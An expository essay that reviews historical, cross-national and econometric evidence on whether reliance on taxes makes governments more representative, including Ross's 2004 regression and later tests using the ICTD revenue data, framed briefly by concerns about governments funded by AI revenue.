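# Does taxation lead to representation? The cross-national and experimental evidence, and what it implies for AI-funded governments

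## The claim that taxation produces representation, and what would test it

One of the oldest claims in political science is that governments that need their citizens' taxes must give those citizens a say, while governments with other sources of money need not. It began as an account of how Europe got its parliaments, and researchers now apply it mostly to developing countries. Mick Moore (2004), in *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, describes the modern form as the expectation that a government's dependence on broadly levied taxes is causally connected to binding limits on its power and settled political representation. Observatory's online essay *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* applies the claim to thousands of years of history and ranks the source of revenue above population size, technology and ideology as a predictor of whether rulers share power.

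The alternative to taxes is windfall revenue, which is government income that citizens do not pay. Moore, in *No representation without taxation*, names only two kinds that matter, foreign aid and income from natural resources. A state that relies mainly on such outside income, usually from oil, is called a rentier state. If the claim is right, a rentier state has little reason to respond to its citizens.

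Artificial intelligence has revived the question. If AI systems come to do most paid work, a government could get most of its revenue from those systems or the firms that own them, and little from taxes on ordinary citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such a government would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the concern to support a new tax on AI. Both papers use rentier states as their precedent, so both depend on the claim that taxation produces representation.

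### The historical story and its critics

In the usual account, kings who ran out of money in wartime had to grant rights in exchange for more. English barons made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215, after he had lost his lands in France and needed funds. Four centuries later, the Stuart kings were short of money and pressed their subjects for taxes, and the struggle that followed left Parliament sovereign. American colonists later refused to pay taxes to a Parliament in which they had no seats, and their slogan was "no taxation without representation."

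Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, disputes almost every part of this account. Parliament already existed in the 1200s, so the Stuarts' troubles cannot explain its origin. Magna Carta followed nearly two decades of extortionate levies, which only a strong crown could have raised. Two of its sixty-three articles dealt with taxation, later reissues dropped both, and the barons did not ask for a parliament anywhere in it. By 1400, Parliament had asked kings forty times to reconfirm the Charter when they wanted taxes. The kings kept breaking the promise and the taxes continued, so Parliament got little in return. The American colonists' demand for representation ended in a revolution, and their representative practices grew out of existing colonial institutions.

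Boucoyannis argues that representation began as a duty. The king ordered counties and towns to send delegates, at local expense, with full legal power to bind the people at home, who then could not refuse to pay what the delegates had agreed. This system could work only if the crown could enforce such orders everywhere. French assemblies bargained much harder. They refused money for wars that had not yet started, and in some cases got refunds when the war never came. Yet the French Estates-General did not meet between 1614 and the Revolution in 1789.

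In *Medieval Institutions*, Boucoyannis counts what the early meetings of Parliament were for. At most a third of those before 1350 dealt with taxation, and only 15 percent did in the two decades before the "Model Parliament" of 1295. Lawsuits and petitions for justice kept Parliament meeting regularly. The count is good evidence that taxation alone could not have sustained Parliament, but weaker evidence that taxation was unimportant, since a king may have made his largest concessions at the few meetings where he needed money.

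Taxation still has a role in this account, but it comes earlier. Nobles whom the crown already taxed heavily had a reason to attend Parliament and watch the crown. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake*, a short brief on Boucoyannis's research, three-quarters of the English nobility attended. But groups powerful enough to bargain tended to evade their obligations or seek private deals. So the demand for a say follows taxes that the state has already managed to collect, and it matters a great deal whether the state taxes the powerful.

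Michael Herb's *Taxation and Representation* (2003) gives a different reason to doubt the usual account. It argues that assemblies mattered because they helped collect taxes. Two later datasets fit this well. *Window of Opportunity* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato 2023) covers forty-four medieval European monarchies and finds that none created a parliament before it had self-governing towns. Those towns had become essential to urban tax collection, and a king without a bureaucracy could do little if they stalled. Once a monarchy had such towns, war made a parliament more likely. A kingdom that averaged one conflict a year over a quarter-century was 5.6 percentage points more likely to found one in a given year than a kingdom that never fought.

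The English evidence is more detailed. *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments* (Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer, 2022) traced 554 medieval towns, some of which had won the right to collect their own taxes and run their own law enforcement. *The economic origins of self-governance* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that towns with these rights were about 40 percentage points more likely to be summoned to Parliament than otherwise similar towns. Kings may also have favored them for other reasons, but the pattern is what we would expect if seats went to the people who could deliver tax revenue.

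Part of the disagreement is over what needs explaining. Cox and colleagues date a parliament from the year townsmen first joined a council that controlled taxes, which for England is 1265. Boucoyannis starts with the nobles' meetings of 1216 and treats the townsmen as latecomers with little power. Both accounts could hold if a crown was strong enough to summon its nobles but lacked the officials to collect taxes in every town. If Herb and Cox and colleagues are right, though, the medieval bargain was possible only for a time. Cox and colleagues think the opportunity ended when rulers built central tax bureaucracies, which nearly every modern government has.

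### Four steps, each of which can fail

The claim that taxation produces representation has four steps. The government needs its citizens' money (need), citizens who pay taxes demand more of the government (demand), the government gives in to those demands (concession), and what it concedes becomes a lasting institution (institution). If any step fails, taxation does not produce representation.

A government with a windfall is the clearest example of one that doesn't need its taxpayers' cooperation. Researchers usually measure this need by tax reliance, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes other than those on natural resources. They have to check how each dataset classifies resource taxes. The newer datasets count them as non-tax revenue, because a levy on an oil company is legally a tax but has the political effect of a windfall. The need can also be absent in a country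 without oil, if the government collects taxes so efficiently that it never has to ask for anyone's cooperation.

Taxation does not create demand for representation if people do not notice that they are paying. Direct taxes, such as those on income or property, are charged visibly to a person or firm. Indirect taxes, such as value-added tax and tariffs, are included in prices, so a shopper may pay a good deal of value-added tax over a year without thinking of it as money given to the state. People may also respond to a tax by evading it. Or citizens may feel ownership, the sense that public money belongs to people like them whatever its source. Someone who feels that way about oil money will be as angry at its theft as any taxpayer, and taxes then add nothing. Finally, citizens may react to the tax itself or to the tax relative to the services it buys, and Michael Ross's cross-national test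 separates these two versions of the claim.

Tax bargaining is the process by which taxpayers win concessions from a government that needs their compliance. It may be an open negotiation, or it may be indirect, as when officials change course after years of evasion and protest. A fiscal contract is the exchange itself, explicit or tacit, in which citizens pay taxes and the government gives them services or a say in how it governs. A government that builds clinics to keep taxpayers quiet has therefore kept its side of a fiscal contract without giving anyone a vote. A government can also use the police against taxpayers who resist, instead of making concessions.

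The English kings repeatedly failed their subjects at the stage of institution, by making promises and then forgetting them. Boucoyannis also separates the emergence of representative institutions from their survival and their extension to new groups, and thinks bargaining may explain extension even though it does not explain emergence. The fear about AI concerns survival in countries that already have parliaments, so evidence about how parliaments began is only indirectly relevant.

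### Representation, democracy, accountability and responsiveness

Writers on taxation often use "representation" and "democracy" as if they meant the same thing. Representation means institutions, such as elected assemblies, through which citizens share in government decisions. Democracy also requires that nearly all adults can vote and that their votes can remove the government. The main European parliaments existed for centuries before universal suffrage, so a theory that explains representation need not explain democracy.

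Accountability is citizens' ability to make rulers explain their actions and to reward or punish them. Responsiveness is how far a government does what citizens want, whether or not they could punish it for failing to. For example, a governor appointed by the central government who repairs a road because local traders asked is responsive, but the traders have no way to make the next governor do the same.

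Researchers who compare countries mostly score them on democracy. Those who study local budgets look at schools, roads and theft, which tells them about responsiveness and sometimes accountability. Experimenters record what citizens do, such as whether they complain or punish a leader who steals. All of these outcomes are relevant to the claim, but a result for one does not establish the others. If taxed citizens attend more public meetings, that supports the demand step, but the government may still not respond to them.

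### A small model of the ruler's choice

The short algebraic model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what the claim has to assume. *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, 1985) is its forerunner, and models how particular private groups gain control over public policy when a government needs revenue.

A ruler has non-tax revenue N and bills the citizens for taxes T. If the ruler concedes nothing, citizens pay a share c0 of the bill and hide the rest. If the ruler grants them a say, they pay a larger share, c1. Let v(x) be the value the ruler places on having revenue x, and let K be the cost of the concession, measured on the same scale: lost freedom of action, perhaps a risk of losing office. The ruler concedes when

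v(N + c1·T) − v(N + c0·T) > K.

Suppose v is the natural logarithm, so that each doubling of revenue is worth the same to the ruler. Let T = 100, c0 = 0.4, c1 = 0.7 and K = 0.3. With no other income, the ruler gets revenue of 70 by conceding and 40 by refusing. The gain from conceding is ln(70/40) = 0.56, which is more than the cost K, so the ruler concedes. With a windfall of N = 200, the totals are 270 and 240. The gain falls to ln(270/240) = 0.12, which is less than K, so the ruler refuses. The ruler stops conceding once N exceeds about 46.

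| Non-tax revenue N | Revenue without a concession | Revenue with a concession | Gain if v is logarithmic | Gain if v is linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 0.56 | 30 |
| 46 | 86 | 116 | 0.30 | 30 |
| 200 | 240 | 270 | 0.12 | 30 |

If v is linear, v(x) = x, the two N terms cancel and the gain is (c1 − c0)·T, which is 30 whatever the windfall N. The claim therefore holds only if extra revenue is worth less to a ruler who already has plenty. That is plausible for a ruler who pays the army first and then buys palaces, but less plausible for one in an arms race, who can always use more revenue.

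The ruler can also refuse without a windfall. If N stays at zero but a better tax office raises c0 to 0.65, the gain from conceding drops to ln(70/65) = 0.07, and the ruler refuses. This is Herb's point in another form. Boucoyannis's history is a more serious challenge to the model, because there the crown that could already make people pay is the one that ended up with a parliament. The model can't explain this, since it takes the citizens' behavior as given and leaves out the possibility that heavy taxation leads them to organize in the first place.

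The argument also leaves out that a ruler can take the concession back after collecting the money, as the English kings did. It also ignores that oil money can pay for police or cheap bread, which makes it safer for a ruler to refuse concessions, whatever happens to taxes. So if oil-rich countries are less democratic, that would not by itself show that the lack of taxation is the reason.

### Which study tests which step

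No single design covers the chain well. Each kind of study bears on particular steps:

| Kind of study | What researchers compare | Steps it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressions across countries | Tax reliance and democracy, over many countries and years | The whole chain at once |
| Case comparisons | The order of events in a few countries | Demand, concession and, over decades, institution |
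| Studies of local budgets | What governments do with tax money and with windfalls | Concession, mostly as responsiveness |
| Laboratory and survey experiments | People who pay a tax, or think about one, and people who do not | Demand |
| Randomized tax campaigns | Places with and without a new collection drive | Demand, sometimes concession |

A regression estimates how an outcome differs, on average, between cases that differ in one respect but are alike in other measured respects. A researcher might use one to test whether countries that rely more on taxes are more democratic than equally rich countries that rely less on them. The result can mislead if an unmeasured factor affects both taxation and democracy, or if democracy affects taxation. Boucoyannis notes that rulers with established parliaments collected more tax per person than rulers without them, so a correlation could arise because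 representation produces taxation. If the regression finds no relationship, it doesn't show which step between taxation and representation failed.

Fixed effects deal with part of this problem. The researcher compares each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything about the country that does not change. Cox and colleagues did this with their monarchies, which accounts for terrain, soil and how strong each ruler was at the start. They also gave each period its own baseline, to account for shocks that hit every country, such as the plague. Neither step removes the influence of other things that changed in one country at the same time as its taxes. An economic crisis, for example, can bring both new taxes and street protests.

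An instrumental variable is an outside event that changes taxation but affects politics in no other way. If a researcher can find one, the political changes that follow it must be due to taxation. The second condition is hard to meet. A jump in the world oil price, for example, might lead an oil exporter to cut taxes, but it also gives the government more money to spend on soldiers or subsidies. The researcher would then attribute the political effects of that spending to taxation. Statistical tests can sometimes cast doubt on an instrument, but they cannot prove it sound, so readers have to judge the argument for it.

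Random assignment avoids the problem by choosing at random who gets taxed. With enough people or neighborhoods in each group, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is due to either the tax or chance. Researchers can randomize a fee in a laboratory game or the order in which collectors visit a city's neighborhoods, and follow people for months or a few years. They cannot randomize national tax systems and wait a century to see whether parliaments develop, so the evidence on the institution step comes from history and from comparisons between countries.

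## Ross's test of 113 countries

In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2004) tested whether the need for tax revenue forces governments to democratize, using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The results supported one version of the claim but not another. Moore (2007), in *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance?*, counts the article as one of the two most rigorous statistical tests of how taxation affects governance. Khan (2014), in *From Revenues to Democracy?*, still knew of no other cross-country study that looked for an effect of taxation on democracy, although several had looked for the reverse.

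### Two reasons to object to a tax

Ross distinguished two versions of the claim behind "no taxation without representation", which differ in what taxpayers object to. In the pure anti-tax model, people object to the taxes themselves, so they demand more say in government as taxes rise, regardless of how the money is spent. In the cost–benefit model, people rebel when taxes are high relative to the services they receive, so a government can tax them heavily without trouble if it spends the money on things they want.

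Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* links the anti-tax model to the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan and the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The cost–benefit model goes back to Bates and Lien, in whose model citizens demand representation once the ratio of services to taxes falls below some threshold.

The two models can make different predictions. Suppose a government doubles its taxes and spends all the new money on schools and clinics that people value. The anti-tax model predicts more pressure for representation, and the cost–benefit model does not. Now suppose that oil revenue collapses and the government stops subsidizing fuel and rice but leaves taxes unchanged. The anti-tax model predicts no added pressure, while the cost–benefit model predicts more, because people are getting less for the same taxes.

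Ross's example was Indonesia. Shortly before President Suharto fell in 1998, Indonesian taxes were low compared with GDP, so the anti-tax model gave little reason to expect a revolt. But those taxes covered 100 percent of government spending, with no subsidy from oil, aid or loans.

The example shows how far apart the two measures can be, but it is weak evidence for either model. Indonesia was in a severe financial crisis at the time, which could have brought down the regime whatever its tax system. The 100 percent figure is also questionable. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) point out in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* that older revenue datasets often mixed taxes on natural resources with other taxes. Indonesia exported oil, so some of the revenue recorded as taxes may have been windfall revenue.

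Kato and Tanaka (2019), in *Does taxation lose its role in contemporary democratisation?*, later applied the cost–benefit model to value-added tax, which many autocracies adopted on the advice of international organizations. They argue that these governments often fail to provide public goods that match the new tax burden, and that this provokes collective action.

### The design

Ross gave each model its own measure. Tax/GDP is tax revenue divided by national income, which measures how heavy the tax burden is. Tax/Spend is tax revenue divided by government spending, which measures how much of that spending taxpayers fund. Tax reliance is similar to Tax/Spend, but its denominator is government revenue instead of spending, and it excludes taxes on natural resources.

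The outcome is a regime score from 0 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). Ross built it from Polity, a dataset that scores countries each year on features such as how far institutions constrain the executive and how open politics is to citizens. Polity's own scale runs from −10 to +10, so one point on Ross's scale equals two on Polity's. Because the score describes institutions, it measures representation and democracy together, but not responsiveness.

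The model can be written like this:

Regime(i, t) = a + b·Tax(i, t−k) + c·Regime(i, t−k) + d·Z(i) + e(i, t)

- Regime(i, t) is the score of country i in year t.
- Tax(i, t−k) is the tax measure k years earlier: Tax/GDP to test the anti-tax model, Tax/Spend to test the cost–benefit model. Ross tried lags of three, five and ten years.
- Regime(i, t−k) is the country's own score at that earlier date.
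- Z(i) stands for six other characteristics that the model holds constant (the controls), and d for their coefficients.
- a is a constant, and e(i, t) is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

The coefficient of interest, b, compares countries that had the same regime score five years ago and the same values on the other controls, but different levels of taxation. It measures how much more democratic the higher-tax country is now, on average, for each unit of difference in the tax measure.

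The controls matter because rich countries both tax more and are more democratic. Moore reports that in 1995–2000 taxes averaged 13 percent of GDP in low-income countries, 19 percent in middle-income countries and 36 percent in high-income ones. Any simple comparison will therefore show that heavily taxed countries are more democratic, even if taxes have no effect on democracy.

Ross pooled the data, counting each country in each year as one observation. With 113 countries and 27 years, there are at most about 3,000 observations, fewer if data are missing. These contain much less information than 3,000 independent observations would, because a country's taxes and institutions usually change little from one year to the next.

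### The results

| Lag | Coefficient on Tax/GDP | Coefficient on Tax/Spend | Change in regime score when Tax/Spend rises by 0.22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | −0.004 | 0.451 | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 0.002 | 1.020 | 0.22 |
| 10 years | 0.010 | 2.220 | 0.49 |

The anti-tax model fails, because the coefficients on Tax/GDP are close to zero and change sign between the three-year and five-year lags. Even if we read the largest coefficient as the effect of one percentage point of GDP, raising taxes by ten points of GDP would increase a government's democracy score by only a tenth of a point a decade later.

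The coefficients on Tax/Spend are all positive and grow with the lag. At a three-year lag the p-value is 0.053, meaning that if there were no relationship, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 5.3% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. Ross's case therefore depends mostly on the longer lags.

One standard deviation in Tax/Spend, a typical difference between observations, is 0.22. A rise of that size would take a government from covering 60 percent of its spending with taxes to covering 82 percent. After ten years, its predicted score would be 2.220 × 0.22 = 0.49 higher, or about half a point on the ten-point scale. This is an average, and regimes often change in jumps, so the same half-point rise could come from one country in ten moving up five points while the other nine stayed where they were.

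The lagged regime score makes it possible to work out a long-run effect. In the five-year model its coefficient is 0.646, so a country keeps about 65 percent of any gain from one five-year period to the next. Suppose Tax/Spend rises by a full unit and stays there. The score is 1.020 higher after five years. Five years later the country has kept 0.646 × 1.020 of that and gained another 1.020, for a total of 1.68. The additions keep shrinking, and the total approaches

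1.020 / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 2.9 points.

A full unit is the difference between a government that collects no taxes and one that funds its whole budget with them. So the largest change most governments could make would move the score by less than three points out of ten, and it would take decades. For a rise of one standard deviation, the long-run effect is about 0.6 points. These estimates depend on the coefficients staying the same throughout, which 27 years of data cannot establish.

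Ross then checked several other explanations, and none changed the conclusion. Ross considered the quality of government, since a competent state might be better both at collecting taxes and at sustaining democracy, and the size of government, since low spending alone can make Tax/Spend high. Ross also added controls for individual years, because many countries democratized at once when the Cold War ended, and for region, in case the result came from a few places such as the Middle East, where taxes are low and autocracies common.

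Bates and Lien's model has a threshold, but the regression fits a straight line, which assumes that a rise in Tax/Spend from 0.2 to 0.4 has the same effect as a rise from 0.8 to 1.0. If citizens revolt only when the bargain becomes intolerable, the average slope will understate the effect near that point and overstate it everywhere else.

### What else changes Tax/Spend

The most serious difficulty is in the arithmetic of the measure. A government can spend only what it collects in taxes, receives from other sources or borrows:

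Spending = Taxes + Non-tax revenue + Borrowing

Dividing by spending and rearranging gives

Tax/Spend = 1 − (Non-tax revenue + Borrowing) / Spending.

Tax/Spend is therefore one minus the share of spending funded by sources other than taxes. It rises when taxes go up, but also when windfalls or deficits shrink. The invented budgets below show how different these causes can be.

| What happens | Taxes | Non-tax revenue | Borrowing | Spending | Tax/Spend |
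| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting budget | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Higher taxes replace borrowing | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Higher taxes pay for new services | 80 | 25 | 15 | 120 | 0.67 |
| The windfall shrinks | 60 | 5 | 15 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Lenders stop lending | 60 | 25 | 0 | 85 | 0.71 |

Tax/Spend reaches 0.75 both when taxes rise by a quarter and when the windfall shrinks while taxes stay the same. The cost–benefit model treats these cases alike because in both, citizens get less government for each unit of tax. But windfalls also pay for soldiers and political allies, so losing one can bring down a regime for reasons that have nothing to do with taxpayers.

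Events in Africa fit this second account. Morrison cites the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, who argued that a fiscal crisis encouraged democratization there. The crisis arose partly because donors had become more willing to withhold aid from governments that violated human rights. Leaders could no longer afford their networks of clients, and the old political elite was more likely to split. Tax/Spend would tend to rise in such a crisis and democracy would follow, but the people who turned on the ruler would be those who had been receiving money, not taxpayers.

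Pakistan is harder to classify. According to Khan, General Pervez Musharraf took power in a coup and promised parliamentary elections within three years, arguably because the government was short of money. International sanctions had cut it off from outside funds, and popular resistance had blocked a drive to register taxpayers. This combination of need and resistance fits a tax bargain, but without the sanctions the government might not have needed the revenue.

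Borrowing raises the same problem. Moore notes that modern governments can borrow heavily abroad, which gives them some independence from their own taxpayers. When the loans stop, Tax/Spend rises. Foreign lending to Latin America largely stopped in 1982, and civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil over the next three years. Ross's controls for individual years cannot remove this effect, because a debt crisis affects debtor countries much more than others.

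Morrison's statistics give the rival reading more support. Non-tax revenue makes up about a quarter of government revenue worldwide, and between 1973 and 2001 it made both dictatorships and democracies more stable. Dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spent more on social programs, while democracies with more of it taxed their elites less. For dictatorships, Morrison's explanation is close to the cost–benefit model, since in both people tolerate a ruler who gives them services they have not paid for. But Morrison's mechanism would also work on citizens who pay no tax.

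The two accounts differ more clearly for democracies. If Morrison is right, a democracy that loses its windfall has to tax its elites more, which makes them more likely to support a coup. Its Tax/Spend would rise and its regime score might fall, the opposite of Ross's finding. A model with one coefficient for all countries averages over this difference. Estimating the relationship separately for countries that began as dictatorships and those that began as democracies would help distinguish the two accounts.

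Controlling for the size of government doesn't solve the problem. With spending held constant, any rise in taxes means an equal fall in other funding, so the regression can't separate the effects of the two. It is better to include taxes and non-tax revenue as separate variables. Prichard and colleagues later did this with better data and found more consistent evidence for harm from non-tax revenue than for a benefit from taxes.

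If the effect Ross found comes from tax bargaining, taxing citizens as well could make a government with a large windfall more accountable. If it comes from the windfall itself, new taxes would achieve little while the windfall continued. The near-zero coefficients on Tax/GDP make explanations based on the tax burden alone unconvincing, but they are consistent with either of these two readings.

### Differences between countries that do not change

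Ross's model has no country fixed effects. Khan makes this a central criticism because the claim is that a country becomes more democratic when it starts to tax more. But a pooled regression also picks up lasting differences between countries.

The omission has mattered elsewhere in research on democracy. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004) revisited the finding that richer countries are more democratic. When they added country fixed effects to post-1945 data, the association disappeared. Rich countries were still more democratic than poor ones, but countries that grew richer did not become more democratic as a result.

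The lagged regime score in Ross's model gives partial protection, because it means the model compares countries with the same starting score. But suppose two countries both score 5, and one is an old democracy recovering from a coup while the other is a long-standing autocracy that has briefly loosened its controls. Over the next ten years, the first country's score is likely to rise and the second's to fall, as each returns to its usual level. If the old democracy happens to fund its government with taxes, its recovery will look like an effect of taxation in the model's results.

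Ross's coefficients are consistent with this problem. If the five-year model described a steady process, the coefficient on Tax/Spend would be about 0.66 at three years and 1.68 at ten. The actual estimates are 0.451 and 2.220, so the relationship is weaker than expected over short periods and stronger over long ones. Taxes may take a long time to affect politics. But a country's starting score also predicts its later score less well at longer lags, so the tax coefficient could pick up more of the permanent differences between countries.

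Moore warns that comparing countries with very different incomes over long periods can produce a spurious link between taxes and democracy, but considers Ross's work valid because it deals with changes over a few years. That defense is stronger for the three-year lag than for the ten-year one, and the three-year estimate is the smallest.

Khan's own results for 1990–2009 give a rough idea of how much fixed effects can matter. Khan measured taxes as a share of GDP and held income from natural resources constant. The pooled model explained 29 percent of the variation in democracy scores and the fixed-effects model explained 87 percent, so most of the variation lay in lasting differences between countries. Adding fixed effects cut the tax coefficient by almost half, to 0.12 points on Polity's 21-point scale for each percentage point of GDP. Ross's coefficient might shrink by a similar proportion,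 or it might disappear as the income coefficient did.

Adding fixed effects to Ross's equation would only partly fix the problem, though. Khan explains that the usual method for removing fixed effects gives unreliable estimates when the model also includes the country's earlier score. Researchers then need more complex methods, which require their own assumptions.

### Missing data and the order of events

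The International Monetary Fund (IMF) revenue figures of the time had many gaps. Prichard and colleagues call the data behind Ross's article incomplete and problematic, and think this raises major questions about how robust the results are. According to Moore, figures are especially sparse or unreliable for governments that depend on foreign aid or resource exports. These governments have the lowest Tax/Spend, and their data matter most to the test.

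It is hard to say which way the gaps bias the result. If the aid- and oil-funded governments that publish accounts are the more open ones, the data leave out the harshest autocracies with low Tax/Spend, and Ross's coefficient is too small. If resource taxes count as ordinary taxes, some oil states wrongly appear to depend on their taxpayers, which would also tend to weaken the measured relationship if those states are autocratic. Other errors could make the relationship look stronger than it is.

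The theory also doesn't specify how long taxpayers take to get results. Ross reasonably tried three lags, but his findings don't fit the Indonesian example well. Indonesia's regime fell soon after taxes reached 100 percent of spending, while in the full sample the relationship is weakest at the shortest lag.

Democracy could also change taxes, which would be reverse causation. To address this, Ross measures taxes three to ten years before the regime score and holds the earlier regime score constant. A country that already taxed differently because it was already democratic should therefore not create a false effect. Khan thinks this is not enough to establish a causal relationship. Governments can act in anticipation of a change in regime. For example, a military ruler who plans to hand over power may first cut the deficit, and Tax/Spend will then rise before the elections without having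 helped cause them.

An instrumental variable would be a stronger answer. *Taxation and Democratization* (Baskaran 2014) later used the introduction of value-added taxes and independent revenue authorities as instruments, and found that revenue had a mild positive effect on democracy.

Some likely effects of democracy on public finance would hide Ross's result. Moore observes that governments under parliamentary control could historically borrow at lower interest rates, and Khan suggests that donors may give more aid to democratic countries. Both would lower Tax/Spend in democracies, while Ross found that high Tax/Spend goes with more democracy. Reverse causation is therefore a smaller threat to the finding than the missing fixed effects. Both objections are less damaging than the fact that Tax/Spend can rise either because a government taxes more or because it has lost other funding.

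## Later cross-national tests with better data

Ross could not tell whether governments became more democratic because they taxed their citizens or because they lacked other money. To find out, researchers needed data that recorded taxes and windfalls separately for most countries, which the international series in use at the time did not provide.

### Rebuilding the revenue data

The two main ways a government can take money from an oil company are corporate tax, which other firms also pay, and royalties, which are payments for the right to extract the oil. The IMF and the World Bank often grouped the corporate tax with all other taxes and recorded the royalties as non-tax revenue. Suppose two governments each collect 10 from ordinary taxpayers and 30 from an oil company, one through royalties and the other through corporate tax. Taxes make up 25 percent of recorded revenue for the first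 and 100 percent for the second, even though both depend equally little on their citizens for revenue.

The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), a research centre in Britain, created its Government Revenue Dataset to fix this. Prichard and colleagues used it to study democracy in a 2014 working paper, which they revised and published in 2018. The dataset covered 188 countries from 1990 to 2010, with almost 70 percent more observations for developing countries than the IMF's main series. Its compilers mostly used the IMF's reports on individual countries to separate taxes on natural resources from other taxes. For decentralized countries, they included state and provincial revenue where they could, because central government accounts alone would understate total taxes.

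The dataset allows a cleaner measure of tax reliance:

Tax reliance = T / (T + N)

Here T is revenue from taxes other than those on natural resources, and N is all other government revenue except aid. Ross's Tax/Spend rises when lenders stop lending. Tax reliance avoids this problem because it leaves out borrowing, but it still rises when a windfall shrinks. Prichard and colleagues therefore also entered T and N as separate variables, each as a share of GDP.

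N still combines resource revenue with fees, fishing licenses and the profits of state companies, because researchers cannot consistently separate them using the available sources. But every country in the study where N exceeds 10 percent of GDP is a major resource producer, so the large differences in N between countries come from oil, gas and minerals. Prichard and colleagues left out aid because the figures are poor and because donors supervise how governments spend it. Their results therefore apply to resource windfalls and provide little evidence about aid.

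### Taxes and windfalls as separate variables

In the raw averages, ordinary taxes supplied less than 60 percent of government revenue in 29 countries. Only three of these (Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela) averaged at least 50 on the Polity democracy score, which is a lenient standard. This is the same score Ross used, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

Comparing averages cannot rule out other causes, so Prichard and colleagues ran regressions. They used several methods because each has some weakness with data like these. The table shows their basic results, with national income held constant.

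| Method | What it relies on | Tax reliance | Taxes (T/GDP) | Non-tax revenue (N/GDP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled regression | All differences, between and within countries | 4.4* | 3.9 | −9.1* |
| Country fixed effects | Changes within each country | 0.3 | −17.5* | −6.8 |
| Difference GMM | Year-to-year changes, with a country's earlier data as instruments | 2.9 | −18.4 | −4.3 |
| System GMM | The same, plus lasting differences between countries | 18.1* | −11.7 | −26.0* |
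| Mean group | A separate slope for each country, then the average | 14.3* | 73.7* | −137.2* |

GMM (generalized method of moments) corrects the bias that arises when a model includes both fixed effects and the country's earlier democracy score. Stars mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Each number is the predicted change in the democracy score when the revenue measure goes from 0 to 1, so an extra percentage point has a hundredth of that effect. The first four rows show the change after one year, but the last row shows a long-run relationship, so its numbers are not comparable with the others.

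The coefficient on non-tax revenue is negative in every row and significant in three. The coefficient on taxes is significantly positive in one row, significantly negative in another and indistinguishable from zero in the rest. The positive result came from the mean group model. When Prichard and colleagues added population and civil war to that model, the tax coefficient fell to 52 and lost its significance, while the non-tax coefficient became more negative, at −155.

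So the benefit of tax reliance comes mainly from the absence of windfalls. The estimated effect also depends on the method. Fixed effects and difference GMM, which use only changes within countries, detect no effect of tax reliance. Prichard and colleagues think the effect builds up over many years, so methods based on yearly changes miss it. That is plausible, but the two methods that detect a large effect also have weaknesses. System GMM draws partly on lasting differences between countries, and the mean group method cannot separate the effect of taxes on democracy from the effect of democracy on taxes.

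The size of the effect is also uncertain. Prichard and colleagues compare Senegal, where taxes supplied 91 percent of revenue, with Nigeria, where they supplied 22 percent. In the system GMM estimates with all the controls, moving from Senegal's tax reliance to Nigeria's lowers the democracy score by 11 points after a year and about 80 points in the long run, which is most of the scale. The mean group estimate of the long-run difference is 14 points. The GMM long-run effect is so large because the estimated share of any change in a country's score that persists from one year to the next is 87 percent. If the true share were 80 percent, which is within the margin of error, the long-run effect would be about 55 points.

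The main result held when Prichard and colleagues left out the rich countries of the OECD, so it is not simply due to rich democracies taxing heavily and having little oil. When they used other measures of democracy, system GMM gave similar results wherever the model passed its diagnostic tests, but the mean group results mostly disappeared.

### What the asymmetry does to the claim

The regression holds taxes constant when estimating the effect of non-tax revenue, so it compares governments that tax their citizens equally but have windfalls of different sizes. Countries with larger windfalls still tend to be less democratic, and a lighter tax burden cannot explain the difference.

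The finding fits the step of need, since the small model of the ruler's choice also holds the tax bill constant while the windfall grows. But it fits equally well with the explanation that windfalls simply pay for soldiers and favors, in which taxpayers play no role. The finding gives little support to the step of demand, which predicts that taxes have a positive effect.

Prichard and colleagues offer three reasons why taxation might matter despite their mixed tax results, one of which is timing. A government may grant elections first so that people will accept higher taxes later, or it may give in after taxpayers resist and revenue falls. In either case democracy improves before taxes rise, so a regression that tests whether taxes rise first will miss the connection. In the system GMM results, the tax coefficient goes from −12 with a one-year lag to 7 with three years and 22 with five, which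 hints at this timing effect, but none of these coefficients is significant and the five-year model fails a diagnostic test.

Taxpayers may also find it easier to organize and bargain where they already have rights. In one set of models, higher taxes helped democracies survive but did not make autocracies democratic. The estimated effect on survival was significant only without controls, and adding them cut it by half. The third possibility is that high tax revenue is a sign of a capable state, which keeps whatever regime it has. This would produce the same pattern as easier bargaining in democracies, so the regressions cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

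These explanations make the claim much harder to test, because almost any result in a cross-country regression is compatible with tax bargaining if taxes can rise before democracy improves, rise afterwards or fall beforehand. The mixed results also do not show that taxes have no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval around the system GMM estimate runs from about −42 to 19, so the true effect of taxes could be positive and nearly as large as the harm from non-tax revenue.

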